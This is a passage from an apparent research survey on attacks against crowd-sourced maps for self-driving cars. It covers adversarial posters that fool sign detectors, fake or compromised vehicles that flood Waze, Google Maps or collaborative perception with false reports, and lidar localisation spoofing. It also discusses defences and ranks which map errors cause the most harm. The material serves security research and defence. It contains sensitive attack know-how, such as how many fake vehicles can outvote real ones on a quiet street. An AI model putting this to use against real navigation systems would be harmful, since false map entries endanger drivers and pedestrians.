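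Requesting fresh data corrects this imbalance, because the back end then also receives data from cars that did not detect the sign. If the original report was a random mistake, the new data will quickly show that.

Requesting more data helps a strong attack, because the additional cars pass the same poster in the same direction and most of them confirm the false sign. Their reports share the same misleading viewpoint, so they add little independent evidence. A sign faces oncoming traffic, so cars travelling the other way cannot check it either. At a fork, however, cars coming out of the side road see the turn from a different angle, and their reports could contradict the false boundary.

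Agreement may also end the request early. Once the back end has sent out the updated tile, every car's on-board map contains the false sign, so a deceived car finds no difference to report. Only cars that fail to detect the sign now have a reason to upload, and they report it as missing.

### Removing a sign that cars no longer see

It is harder to establish that an object is absent than that it is present. If the back end receives no reports of a mapped sign, the sign may be gone, or it may still be there and no equipped car drove past, something blocked the view or the detectors missed it. To tell these cases apart, the back end needs data on which cars passed, where their cameras pointed and whether they had a clear view.

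If the back end knows all this, each missed detection is useful evidence. Suppose one mapped sign in a thousand has been taken down, and a car with a clear view misses an existing sign 10 per cent of the time, the rate that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues use. Each pass without a detection then multiplies the odds that the sign is gone by about ten, so five in a row raise them to about 100 to 1.

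This calculation fails if the misses have the same cause. A van parked in front of a sign all day can make 30 cars miss it, but those 30 misses provide little more evidence than one. Wijaya and colleagues call such obstacles semi-static because they stay put while a car drives past but move later, so no single drive can reveal that they are temporary. Comparing drives from different days solves this problem for the van, but not for a patch stuck to the sign, which is still there the next day.

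*Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* shows how such errors arise in practice. Zhanabatyrova and colleagues compared drives through a residential area in February and December 2019, and their system correctly found that four signs were gone. On a university campus where nothing had changed, it reported three changes. Two of these reports would have improved the map, because they identified signs that the original map lacked. In the third, the system wrongly reported that a yield sign had disappeared.

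Their system treats a detected sign as one already in the map if it has the same type and lies within 20 metres. It uses 20 metres because the stored and new positions could each be off by 10 metres. The system could therefore miss the removal of a sign if another of the same type, real or false, stood nearby. It would also accept a false sign near a genuine one of that type without reporting a change.

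The researchers keep detected changes in a temporary layer and would make one permanent only after a certain number of vehicles had observed it over a certain number of days. They left both numbers for future work. A stricter rule blocks more attacks but also more genuine changes. Suppose a back end deletes a sign only if none of 30 passing cars detects it. A patch that hides the sign from each car with probability 0.7 would then cause a deletion only about twice in 100,000 attempts, because at least one car would nearly always detect the sign. But if each car also had a 2 per cent chance of falsely detecting a sign at that spot, 45 per cent of signs that had really been removed would stay on the map.

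A strict deletion rule therefore protects false signs as well as real ones. After someone takes the poster down, the false speed limit stays in the map, like any other outdated entry, until enough cars have passed without detecting a sign.

If the back end rebuilds a whole tile from new reports, as in the simulation by Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, it leaves out any sign that gathers too few reports, without needing separate evidence that the sign is gone. This clears out old errors quickly, but it also lets an attacker remove a sign from the map by hiding it from most cars.

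### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have followed a physical attack from the roadside through the merging of a fleet's reports. Lou and colleagues warn of damage to shared maps, but they, like Hu and colleagues, tested only the map that a single car builds for itself.

Other studies cover different parts of the chain. In a work-in-progress paper, *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) changed lane widths directly in a finished map and simulated how a self-driving car responded, without involving a detector or merging. Fukunaga and Sugawara simulated how false lidar signals affect software that builds a map by matching successive laser scans, which tested the mapping algorithm, not agreement between cars. For *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*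 (2015), researchers put false events into the live shared map of the navigation app Waze, but they created the reports in software rather than by deceiving a camera.

The evidence that a detector can be deceived is stronger than the evidence that a false sign would enter the shared map. Ma and colleagues achieved a 97 per cent success rate on two production cars, well above the 70 per cent assumed in the voting example, but they did not examine what the cars uploaded. Simulations and fleet data show that combining many journeys reduces random errors, but the claim that a back end would accept a false sign reported by most cars is an inference from how clustering and voting work. A commercial back end might have additional checks that prevent this, and suppliers do not publish their rules in enough detail to tell.

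Researchers could test part of this inference with the simulator of Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues, which already models the cars, the requests for data and the clustering. They could add one false sign at a fixed place, vary the share of cars that detect it, and record when it enters the map and how long it stays there after the sign is removed from the road. A full test would need many real cars to drive past a poster on a closed road and send their reports to a copy of a working back end, which only a map supplier could provide.

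## False reports from fake or compromised vehicles

An attacker who can send false reports straight to the back end does not need a poster that deceives the detectors of many passing cars. Researchers have tested software-created fake vehicles on the navigation apps Waze and Google Maps. They have also tested how a compromised real car can affect other cars that share sensor data with it as they drive. No published test appears to have sent false detections to a carmaker's HD map, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

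### One fake phone on an empty road

Waze estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of drivers' phones, and drivers can also report accidents, hazards and closures. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) showed that "bot drivers" with false GPS positions could create fake traffic jams in the app and change the routes it recommended. The bots used the genuine app, so a more secure connection between the app and the server would not have stopped them.

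*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* measured what a single Sybil device could do. The researchers ran Waze on a simulated phone and placed false events at more than 50 locations, three times each. An event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Two "not there" responses in a row removed it, but other fake devices could keep it on the map by confirming it. False events also appeared in Google Maps, which copied them from Waze without checking.

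One slow virtual car was enough to create a traffic jam if no real Waze user was on the road. This worked on all 18 roads that the researchers tried in five American states and British Columbia. Where real users were driving at normal speed, the fake cars had to outnumber them. From controlled tests, the researchers inferred that Waze calculated the speed of a road as

(n₁v₁ + n₂v̄) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and v₁ is their speed, n₂ is the number in the smaller group, and v̄ is the average speed of all the cars. If six fake cars report 10 miles per hour and four real ones report 30, the average is 18, but the formula gives 13.2. A rule like this gives extra weight to the majority, which reduces the influence of a few odd reports but also favours an attacker who controls most of the reporting cars.

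A false jam diverted drivers only when Waze estimated that driving through it would take longer than a detour.

To avoid misleading anyone, the researchers chose empty rural roads, worked mostly between two and five in the morning, and kept scanning the area for other Waze users. They stopped two tests because real users came near. They could not detect users who had made themselves invisible in the app, but they believed few people did. They also avoided places where a false jam could divert long-distance trips. Their university's ethics board approved the study.

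### A thousand vehicles on one server

A laptop could run only about ten simulated phones at once, so the researchers worked out how the app communicated with its server and replaced each phone with a small program. An ordinary server could then run 1,000 virtual vehicles using 2 per cent of its processing power. On a secluded Texas highway, these vehicles kept a false traffic jam on the map for nearly all of an hour-long test. One program could register 1,000 accounts in a day.

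The number of fake vehicles an attacker needs to alter a stored map depends on the voting rule and the traffic. Suppose the back end adds a sign if at least half of the vehicles that pass report it. If 30 real cars pass and none reports the false sign, the attacker needs 30 fake ones. On a side street with four real cars, the attacker needs only four. If the rule is instead a fixed minimum of 15 reports, 15 fake vehicles are enough on any road, no matter how many real cars detect no sign there.

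An attacker can also combine false reports with a poster that is too weak to succeed by itself. If the poster deceives 12 of 30 real cars, it falls short of half, but adding six fake vehicles raises the total to 18 reports from 36 vehicles, which could be enough to put a sign into the map.

The Waze results don't show that a carmaker's back end would accept reports from fake vehicles. Anyone can install a navigation app and open an account, but a mapping car reports through manufacturer-supplied hardware. An attacker would first have to obtain credentials that the back end accepts, and suppliers publish little about how they issue or check these credentials.

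### What Waze changed, and Google Maps

The researchers contacted Google before they first wrote up the work in November 2014. *Ghost Riders*, a later account of the same research by Wang et al., describes what followed. By October 2015 the app sent positions only while a person was driving, and it hid the start and end of each trip. These changes mainly addressed another problem the team had found, that fake devices could follow real users. After news coverage in April 2016, Waze also disguised the messages between app and server, but the researchers decoded them within a day and the attack still worked.

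Waze then required a code sent by text message before it showed a user any identifying information about nearby drivers. The researchers got a fake device through this check too. Wang et al. also consider email addresses, CAPTCHAs, phone serial numbers and network addresses, and conclude that none of these reliably authenticates a device if the attacker controls everything on the phone's side of the connection.

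Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm extended this research to Google's service in *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (2022). *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) reports that the attacks on Waze and Google Maps changed the apps' traffic estimates even though the attackers had no devices on the affected roads.

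An attacker can also use real phones. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from February 2020 in which an artist moved dozens of smartphones along a street at walking pace. After about an hour, Google Maps showed a long traffic jam on a nearly empty road. The phones would have passed any test that a device is genuine, and they really were in the street.

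Misleading real drivers to measure the harm would be unethical, so Söderhäll and colleagues simulated attacks using the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany. Half of the simulated vehicles used a navigation service. Across 54 attacks, fake users made up about 3 per cent of the service's users, and drivers who avoided the falsely congested roads took 20 per cent longer on average. The attack was harder than the 3 per cent figure suggests, because fake users averaged 76 per cent of all users on the target roads. The number of fake users mattered only where real users were also on the road.

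As of 2025, Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had deployed a method to prevent or detect Sybil devices. Waze's text-message check made new accounts harder to create, but it did not verify a phone's location.

### Proving that two phones met

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* proposes a defence based on physical encounters between devices, because a program on a server cannot come physically close to a real phone. When two phones appear to be close together, the back end instructs one to broadcast a random string as the name of a WiFi network. The other phone sends the string it receives to the back end. If the strings match, the back end stores a co-location record, which shows that the two devices were within radio range of each other.

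When two cars travelled at about 65 miles per hour in normal traffic, the second phone read the string 98 per cent of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10 per cent of the time beyond 140 metres.

Over weeks, the records form a graph in which each point is a device and each line joins two devices that have met. Each line is weighted by how often the two have met. An attacker can freely fabricate meetings among fake devices, but can link them to real users only by driving around with a physical phone. The fake devices therefore form a cluster with few lines to the rest of the graph.

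An algorithm called SybilRank finds such clusters. It starts with a few trusted points, such as the WiFi networks of hotels and cafés whose locations the back end knows. It gives them all the trust and then spreads it along the lines for a small number of rounds:

tₖ₊₁(v) = Σᵤ tₖ(u) × w(u, v) / W(u)

Here tₖ(u) is the trust that device u has after round k, w(u, v) is the weight of the line between u and v, and W(u) is the total weight of u's lines. Little trust crosses the few lines into the fake cluster before the process stops. The algorithm divides each device's trust by W(u), so a device does not score highly just because it has many lines. It then lists suspects starting with the lowest score.

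The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. They measured how often the algorithm ranked a random fake device as more suspicious than a random real user, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. When the attacker used one physical phone to meet real users, the figure stayed above 98 per cent even after 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to bring it down to 50 per cent. Smaller groups were harder to find, with the figure falling from 99 per cent for a group of 100 fake devices to 90 per cent for a group of 20. A group of 20 could be enough to outvote the real cars on a quiet street.

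These percentages describe the ranking, and the back end still has to choose a cutoff below which it treats devices as fake. In one calculation, the researchers set the cutoff at the bottom 10 per cent. In a network of 11,000 devices, 1,000 of them fake, this flags 1,100, so even a perfect ranking would wrongly flag 100 real users. If there were no fake devices, the same cutoff would wrongly flag a tenth of all users. The researchers also used a mathematical model to generate the meetings in the simulation, because they had no suitable records of real journeys.

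The method reduces privacy because the back end acquires a lasting record of who has been close to whom, even though the random string doesn't identify a phone to people nearby. People who deny the app permission to use WiFi get no records of meetings, and new users have none at first. Wang et al. suggest that the service give both groups' reports less weight and lift this restriction for new users after a trip has produced some meetings. Honest drivers might wait much longer in thinly populated areas, where mapping cars seldom meet and an attacker needs the fewest fake vehicles.

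A co-location record proves only that two devices met. It provides no evidence that either of them later reports the road correctly.

### A real car that sends false data

A compromised car has valid credentials and is physically on the road. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examines what one such car can do to others nearby. In collaborative perception, cars exchange sensor data directly, many times a second, so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. There is no back end or stored map.

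Cars can share data at three stages of processing. They can send raw lidar points, the features that a neural network has calculated from those points, or a finished list of detected objects. False entries in a finished list take no skill, so Zhang and colleagues concentrated on the other two. Let V be the victim's sensor data, A the attacker's, and X the data from an honest car. If f is the processing before sharing and g the processing afterwards, the victim's list of objects is

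y = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X))

The attacker chooses the change δ that best adds or removes an object at a target location, within limits that keep the data plausible.

To fake raw points, the attacking car calculates where its laser beams would have landed if the scene were different. The fake points must follow the physics of a lidar, including the empty "shadow" behind a solid object, or a simple check would expose them. To fake features, the attacker uses the gradients of the shared neural network, much as the designer of an adversarial patch does. A new lidar scan arrives about every 100 milliseconds, which is too little time to compute a change from scratch, so the attacking car prepares each change from the previous scan and adjusts it to the new one.

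In simulated traffic, every version of the attack succeeded more than 86 per cent of the time. The researchers then drove three real vehicles with lidar and Baidu's Apollo driving software at MCity, a test site for connected cars. The attacks ran in real time at the site and could cause collisions and emergency braking. These tests show that the attack is practical, but because they covered only eight recorded scenarios, they give only a rough idea of how often it would work on public roads.

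Encryption and digital signatures don't help, because the attacker alters the data before the car signs it. Secure hardware inside the car could protect the software that processes the data, but Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to deploy and vulnerable to attack.

Their defence looks for contradictions. Each car divides the ground around it into areas that are free, occupied or unknown, and shares this occupancy map along with its sensor data. The receiving car checks that no area is marked free in one map and occupied in another. It then merges the maps and compares the result with its own list of objects. A detected vehicle must not stand in free space, and anything moving on the road must appear in the list.

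This caught 91.5 per cent of attacks, with false alarms in up to 3 per cent of normal cases. It works only if at least one honest car has a view of the place. False alarms would also be a burden in daily use. If one case in a thousand were an attack, about 97 per cent of alarms would be false at the 3 per cent rate.

### From live sharing to a stored map

The 86 per cent success rate does not apply to a stored map. In live sharing, the false data goes straight into the victim's detector, and one attacking car is enough. In a crowd-sourced map, the same car supplies one report among many, and the back end would normally reject it if the others disagree. Also, most of the objects in the live attacks were vehicles and pedestrians, which a map leaves out. However, an attacker who targets a map doesn't have to work within a tenth of a second, and a false entry may last for months.

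Signatures have the same weakness for vehicle reports as for map updates. They show who sent the data and that nobody has changed it since, but a correctly signed report can still contain a false speed limit.

Comparing occupancy maps could work for a stored map if cars also uploaded the areas they found empty. Data from a car with a clear view of an empty verge would then contradict a report of a sign there, which it couldn't do if the car uploaded only detections. But the cars pass at different times, so a contradiction may just mean that someone put up a sign between the two passes.

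The comparison would do little to detect an attack that uses a poster or an altered sign. A real object stands at the reported place, so every honest vehicle's occupancy map shows the space as occupied. The detector misidentifies the object, but an occupancy map does not record what an object is.

### Many identities behind one vehicle

Connected cars that broadcast their position use pseudonyms, temporary identities that they change regularly to avoid being tracked. An attacker can use several of a car's pseudonyms at once to make it look like a line of traffic. Two studies from 2026 try to detect this from how the supposed vehicles move.

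Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, have each car record its GPS positions between roadside radio units, which check and sign the route. A central server then compares every pair of routes P and Q by their Fréchet distance:

D(P, Q) = min over pairings of max d(pᵢ, qⱼ)

The distance D between two routes is the length of the shortest rope that could join two people the whole way if each walked one route without turning back. Fake vehicles have to follow the real car that creates them, so their routes are unusually close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them.

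The algorithm is DBSCAN. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues use it to merge reports of signs and count a tight cluster as evidence that a sign exists, but here a tight cluster is evidence of fraud.

Khan and colleagues report a detection rate of 99 per cent in sparse areas and about 72 per cent fewer false accusations than earlier methods. In dense traffic their method misses more fake vehicles than competing methods do, and it depends on roadside units that the attacker has not compromised. It suits live traffic better than mapping, where reports can arrive days apart and fake vehicles therefore need not travel together.

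Blocking a fake identity achieves little if the same car can switch to another. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to find the car behind the fake identities. It assumes an attacker who has valid certificates and can send any position and speed. A first stage screens messages for unusual behaviour. A graph neural network then classifies each identity as a normal vehicle, a fake one or the source of the attack, learning from both its messages and its links to other identities. The method outperformed earlier ones in four kinds of simulated attack, even when 70 to 95 per cent of the training data had no labels. It identifies the car's radio unit but leaves the driver anonymous.

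Other researchers check the phones that send reports, or compare the reports with what street cameras record. In *ARGUS*, Eryonucu proposes screening phones at registration using a day's record of battery level, temperature and charging, which is hard to fake convincingly for thousands of devices. Tavori and colleagues compare GPS traffic data for Manhattan with vehicle counts from more than 200 street cameras. When they added false congestion to the GPS data, their system detected 91.5 per cent of moderate attacks and about 99 per cent of stronger ones. The cameras help because an attacker who controls phones does not also control the cameras. They would be a less independent check on false signs, because a poster that deceives a car's detector might also deceive one that analyses street-camera images.

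### Who gets the blame

False reports can be traced to their senders. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) assessed 16 attacks on the messages in which cars tell each other what they have detected. The attacks were easy to reproduce but hard to hide, because each false message carries the attacker's certificate. Some messages are also implausible, such as a report of an object beyond the range of the car's sensors. Once a back end has identified a dishonest sender, it can discard everything that sender has reported.

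When someone deceives a vehicle's camera, the resulting errors are traced to the victim, whose certificate is valid and whose co-location records are in order. Ansari and colleagues give the example of an attacker who blinds a car's sensor from outside. The car then fails to report an object that other vehicles detect, and a misbehaviour-detection system could wrongly classify it as malicious.

A common-cause error could make this worse. If a poster deceives 21 of 30 cars, a back end that lowers its trust in vehicles that disagree with the majority would penalise the nine that report the road correctly and give the deceived cars more influence over the next map change.

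The pattern of errors can help an investigator tell the two attacks apart. A dishonest sender is likely to be wrong wherever its reports matter to the attacker, and its fake identities may share a history. The remedy is to exclude these senders. A poster affects one place, and the cars that misreport it are accurate everywhere else and have little in common except their detector. The back end therefore needs to treat reports about that location as unreliable until someone has looked at it.

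## Which map entries do the most harm when they are wrong

The harm from a wrong map entry depends on which function of the vehicle uses it, whether live sensors can correct it, how quickly harm follows and how long the error lasts. A car usually stops at a false stop sign and then drives on, whereas a false lane centreline could lead it into oncoming traffic. A missing entry can also have quite different effects from a false one.

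Sato and colleagues, in their 2025 study of map tampering, classify map features by the functions that use them. They divide planning into three levels: mission planning chooses the route, behaviour planning applies traffic rules and decides on lane changes, and motion planning calculates the exact path. Wrong lanes and centrelines mainly affect mission planning and positioning. Wrong speed limits affect behaviour planning, and added or deleted signs make the car apply the wrong rules. Moving a sign can cause positioning errors in a car that uses it as a landmark. This classification follows from how engineers organise self-driving software, and the researchers tested only the part about lane shape.

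### A lane that is too wide in the map

Sato and colleagues used Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, with a simulator and an open map of Nishi-Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo. They widened a 57-metre stretch of lane at a junction, originally about 3.0 metres wide, in the map but not on the simulated road. They edited the finished map directly, so the experiment covers only what happens after an attack on a crowd-sourced map has succeeded.

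The simulated car was 1.895 metres wide, which leaves about 55 centimetres on each side in a 3.0-metre lane. The researchers treated a shift of more than half a metre as unsafe. They compared whole paths using Fréchet distance, which Khan and colleagues also use to compare vehicle routes.

| Lane width in the map | Deviation of planned path | Deviation of driven path |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m |
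| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Car stopped early |

Each extra half metre of mapped lane width moved the planned path by roughly another 25 centimetres, as expected if the planner follows the middle of the lane and the lane widens on one side only. At 4.5 metres, a car that normally keeps to the middle would extend about half a metre beyond its real lane. At 5.0 metres, the planned path became unrealistic and the car stopped before its destination, so the largest map error did not cause the largest deviation on the road. The figures for the driven path are averages of only three runs.

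In another test, the researchers extended the lane into the opposing lane and added a false centreline, which the car followed closely. The paper shows the resulting path but gives no measurements. A false centreline is potentially worse than a false boundary because it can determine the car's path rather than only limit where the car may drive.

A missing centreline makes a planner less accurate but doesn't direct it anywhere in particular. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that one planner scored 86 out of 100 for how closely it matched human driving when it had a centreline, and 72 when it didn't. Shortening the line from 120 to 30 metres lowered the score by only two points, and storing a point every 10 metres instead of every metre didn't lower it at all.

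Software that predicts other vehicles' movements uses the same lines. *Stay on Track* (2023) tested two prediction models on a benchmark that bends the road into a double turn. The share of predictions that left the road rose from 0.7 to 63.9 per cent for one model and from 1.7 to 67.1 per cent for the other. For versions that describe each vehicle's position relative to the lane, the share rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But the bent road counts as real in the benchmark, so models that follow the map score better. If an attacker had bent the road only in the map, following the map closely would be a weakness.

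*Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) gives an example in which a predicted lane divider disappears between two frames, leaving the planner unsure whether to change lanes or drive straight on. A missing or displaced road edge can make a path across a kerb appear clear, as when Lou and colleagues more than doubled the rate of unsafe paths.

### When cameras can correct a line

Some cars combine the stored map with what their cameras currently detect. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng et al., 2025) damaged the stored map in several ways and measured the accuracy of the combined result.

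| Stored map | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 |
| Up to 10 false elements added | 85.2 |
| Up to 10 real elements deleted | 82.5 |
| Each element shifted by up to 3 m | 81.9 |
| Whole map shifted by up to 3 m | 77.0 |
| Empty | 74.0 |

False elements in the map did little damage, probably because the camera images showed nothing that matched them. The network could recover a deleted element only by detecting it without help from the map. Shifting the whole map did more damage than shifting its elements separately, perhaps because the elements stayed consistent with one another.

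These errors were random, and nothing misleading was in front of the cameras. In a real attack, the light, patch or sticker that caused the false entry may still be there and deceive the next car's cameras too. Live sensors are a much better check once the misleading object is gone, or if the car has a different detector or a lidar.

The network's training also affects how well it can correct the map. Peng and colleagues trained one version only on examples that included a stored map. It scored 82.9 with a map and 16.6 without one, whereas their final version scored 80.9 and 74.0. A stored map can even suppress correct detections. The network in *NavMapFusion* (2025) sometimes left out parts of the road that were visible to the sensors but missing from its navigation map. When more than 70 per cent of the map's lines were missing, it did worse than with no map.

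Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024), in *M3TR*, measured how well a network detects each class without a stored map. The figures are average precision out of 100 on two public driving datasets:

| Class | Argoverse 2 | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Solid lane dividers | 55.4 | 20.0 |
| Road boundaries | 50.3 | 31.8 |
| Lane centrelines | 49.4 | 29.8 |
| Pedestrian crossings | 43.9 | 23.4 |
| Dashed lane dividers | 40.4 | 12.4 |

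Dashed dividers come last on both datasets. Whether a divider is dashed or solid determines whether a car may change lanes. *Mind the map!* (2023) points out that a road boundary often coincides with a physical structure, such as the edge of a pavement. Dividers and crossings are flat paint, which is easier to miss and which tyre tracks can partly hide. Roadworks also move them fairly often.

The map that a car predicts as it drives may omit even the edge of the road. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) examined 113 simulated cases in which a camera-based planner drove off the road. A safeguard that compared the plan with the predicted map intervened in only 27 of them, mostly because the map did not show the edge that the car was about to cross.

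### Lane connections and the route

A false lane connection is more dangerous than a missing one because it can send a car into a closed road or the wrong way down a one-way street. If a real connection is missing, the planner will usually find a detour, though it may find no route to some destinations. Sato and colleagues cite a lawsuit against Google, reported in 2023, in which a family alleged that its maps app had led a man to drive off a collapsed bridge to his death. In that case the map entry was outdated rather than maliciously altered, and the car had a human driver.

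Live sensors are a poor substitute for the map's connections, because a planner needs them long before the junction is in view. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tested a conventional planner without an HD map. The planner relied on the road area that a neural network predicted from camera images. This predicted area often lacked the branch the planner was supposed to take, and the planner left the route more often in turns.

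*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closest to comparing map entries by class. Its researchers removed a simulated car's inputs one at a time and measured its driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations.

| Input removed | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3% |
| Map lines | 94.6 | 99.8% |
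| Stop signs | 94.9 | 99.3% |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 | 98.4% |
| Traffic-light states | 49.7 | 81.6% |
| Lane-level route | 20.6 | 29.0% |

Removing the list of obstacles barely changed the score, even though obstacles matter to a car, because the car could still detect them with its cameras and lidar. Removing the map lines also had little effect, which likewise shows that this car had another source for the information, not that wrong map lines are harmless. Random errors in the map lines had little effect too.

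The car had no substitute for the lane-level route, a chain of points one metre apart. The simulator supplied this route, but a real car would derive it from the lanes and connections in its map. Falsifying only the route or only the destination point had little effect. When the researchers falsified both, the car followed the false route, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road.

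Some errors affect only predictions of what other drivers will do. In examples from *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2022), deleting one lane segment made practically no difference, but deleting several made the model predict another route. The location of an error also matters. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AMap*, hid parts of a predicted map from software that forecasts vehicles' movements. Hiding everything ahead of the car raised the rate of missed forecasts by 21 per cent, while hiding everything behind it did no harm. *OSM vs HD Maps* (2023) found in a few examples that lane-level detail helped at junctions but made little difference on straight or curved roads. A wrong lane is therefore likely to matter more at a junction than between junctions.

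### Traffic lights, signs and speed limits

The map stores a traffic light's position but not its current colour. According to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025), both Autoware and Baidu's Apollo read the colour from camera images and pass it to the planner. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes maps for Autoware that also link every light and sign to the lanes it governs. A wrong link could make a car obey the green light for the next lane while its own light is red.

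A missing traffic light may be worse still if the software looks for lights only where the map has one. In tests of Apollo, *ViSTA* (2021) found that the software's handling of traffic signals seemed to depend entirely on the HD map's annotations. The car in the input-removal test lost nearly half its score without traffic-light states, which suggests how much harm a missing map entry could do if it made a car ignore a light. No published test appears to have deleted a light from the map and then checked how the car behaved at the junction. If the map contains a false light, the camera finds no signal there, and the car may wait or drive on, depending on its software.

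The small change in the input-removal test is weak evidence that stop signs matter little. The baseline score matches the paper's result for 32 routes of 70 metres each, which suggests the test used those routes, and few of them may have included a stop sign. If a stop or yield sign is missing from the map, a car may enter a junction without giving way unless its camera detects the sign or its sensors detect the crossing traffic. A false stop sign makes the car stop unnecessarily, with some risk that the car behind hits it.

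Occasionally, the car may not start again. Apollo stops the car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a bug involving a real stop sign. After an attempted lane change before a right turn, the software could not enter the state that removes the wall, so the car stayed there permanently.

As a precaution, a car could obey whichever is stricter, the map or the camera. It would then stop at a stop sign missing from the map whenever the camera detected the sign, but it would also stop at every false stop sign in the map. Similarly, the rule would protect against a mapped speed limit that is too high but not one that is too low.

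If a map gives 80 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, a car that drives at the higher speed needs about 2.6 times the braking distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The car may still slow down if its sensors detect traffic or a bend, so the error may not cause harm immediately. On a fast road, a false limit of 5 km/h could cause a rear-end collision within seconds. A poster showing such a limit deceived a production car in a test by Ma and colleagues. If the limit is missing, the car may keep to the previous limit or use a default, either of which could be too high or too low.

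Research underrates errors in traffic lights and signs partly because many tests don't count them. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a traffic light or sign in 58 per cent of nuScenes validation scenes, yet most work on driving networks concentrates on vehicles, pedestrians and road shape. In *DriveZero* (2026), extra training reduced a planner's red-light violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all six of its overall scores, which didn't count traffic-light violations, got worse.

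### Crossings and barriers

A false crossing on the map may make a car slow down unnecessarily. If a real crossing is missing from the map, the car may not slow down in advance, but it can still detect people directly. The danger is greatest where a parked vehicle hides someone who is about to cross, because the map entry would have been the only early warning.

Barriers are solid, so lidar can usually detect one that is missing from the map, and a camera often can too. A missing barrier is therefore less dangerous than a missing painted line of the same length, as long as the car detects the barrier in time to brake. A false barrier may block the route or cause a stop, much as MIRAGE's invented boundaries led to false stops in a third of scenes. Lidar can show that the space is empty, but a designer may hesitate to let a car drive through a mapped barrier based on one sensor.

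### Poles and walls used for positioning

If a car misjudges its own position, it will misplace even the correct map entries relative to itself. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving*. The Normal Distributions Transform (NDT), which Autoware and Apollo both use, divides a 3D map of walls, poles and other surfaces into small blocks and summarises the points in each block statistically. The car starts from its previous estimate of its position, then moves and turns its live lidar scan until it best fits these blocks.

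Tanaka and colleagues simulated an attacker who gradually moves the part of the scan that represents a wall or a pair of poles. The scan still appears to fit the map, but at the wrong position. Each wrong position estimate becomes the starting point for the next, and the error can persist after the interference ends.

In four simulated scenes with a stationary car, the largest position errors averaged between 8.7 and 23.9 metres when the car relied on NDT alone, and between 7.0 and 12.3 metres when it also used its motion sensors and speed. In two driving tests, smaller errors were still dangerous. An error of 4.9 metres made the car turn right into the opposing lane, and one of 6.4 metres made it turn left onto the pavement, where it detected guardrails and plants and stopped. In both tests, the car failed to stop for the traffic light because its estimated position was already past the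 stop line.

This attack alters what one car's lidar measures at one place and leaves the stored map unchanged, whereas a false map entry reaches every car that downloads it. The 23.9-metre figure therefore shows how much a positioning failure can matter, but not the effect of a wrong pole in a map. The researchers consider moving real objects impractical where the attacker would have to imitate something as large as a building front.

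The way NDT works suggests that a real wall stored slightly out of place is more dangerous than a wall missing from the map or a false wall in empty space, because the scan still matches it. NDT ignores scan points that have no mapped surface nearby, so a missing wall provides no evidence but does not pull the estimate in any direction. A false wall in empty space would also have little effect, because no scan points would match it. One misplaced pole would probably have little influence among many correct surfaces.

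Fleets that upload only signs and lines do not supply this 3D layer, so a roadside poster could hardly alter it. But some cars, such as those using Dabeer and colleagues' system, find their position by matching signs and lane lines instead. A crowd-sourced sign in the wrong place also causes an error in these cars' estimated position.

### How long a wrong entry lasts

Sato and colleagues use figures from the Automotive Edge Computing Consortium, an industry group, to give typical update intervals for each map layer. Real-time data changes continuously, and learned traffic patterns change every few hours. Lane connections, lane geometry, signs and traffic rules change every few days to weeks, and the 3D base map changes every few weeks to months. Wijaya and colleagues describe a similar scheme in which roadworks and lane closures change within hours, while lanes, signs and rules belong to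 a "permanent static layer".

An error can survive an update if the misleading object is still in place or if the back end needs more passes before it deletes the entry. The update interval is therefore closer to an error's minimum lifetime than to its average lifetime.

The expected number of accidents from a wrong entry is roughly

N × T × u × h

Here N is the number of cars per day that rely on the entry, T is the number of days it stays in the map, u is the chance that live sensors fail to correct it, and h is the chance that an uncorrected error causes an accident. Suppose 200 cars rely on the entry each day, sensors fail to correct the error 5 per cent of the time, and one in 1,000 uncorrected errors causes an accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.14 after two weeks and 0.9 after three months. These illustrative figures show how an error that seldom harms any one car can become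 serious if it stays in the map.

### Comparing the classes

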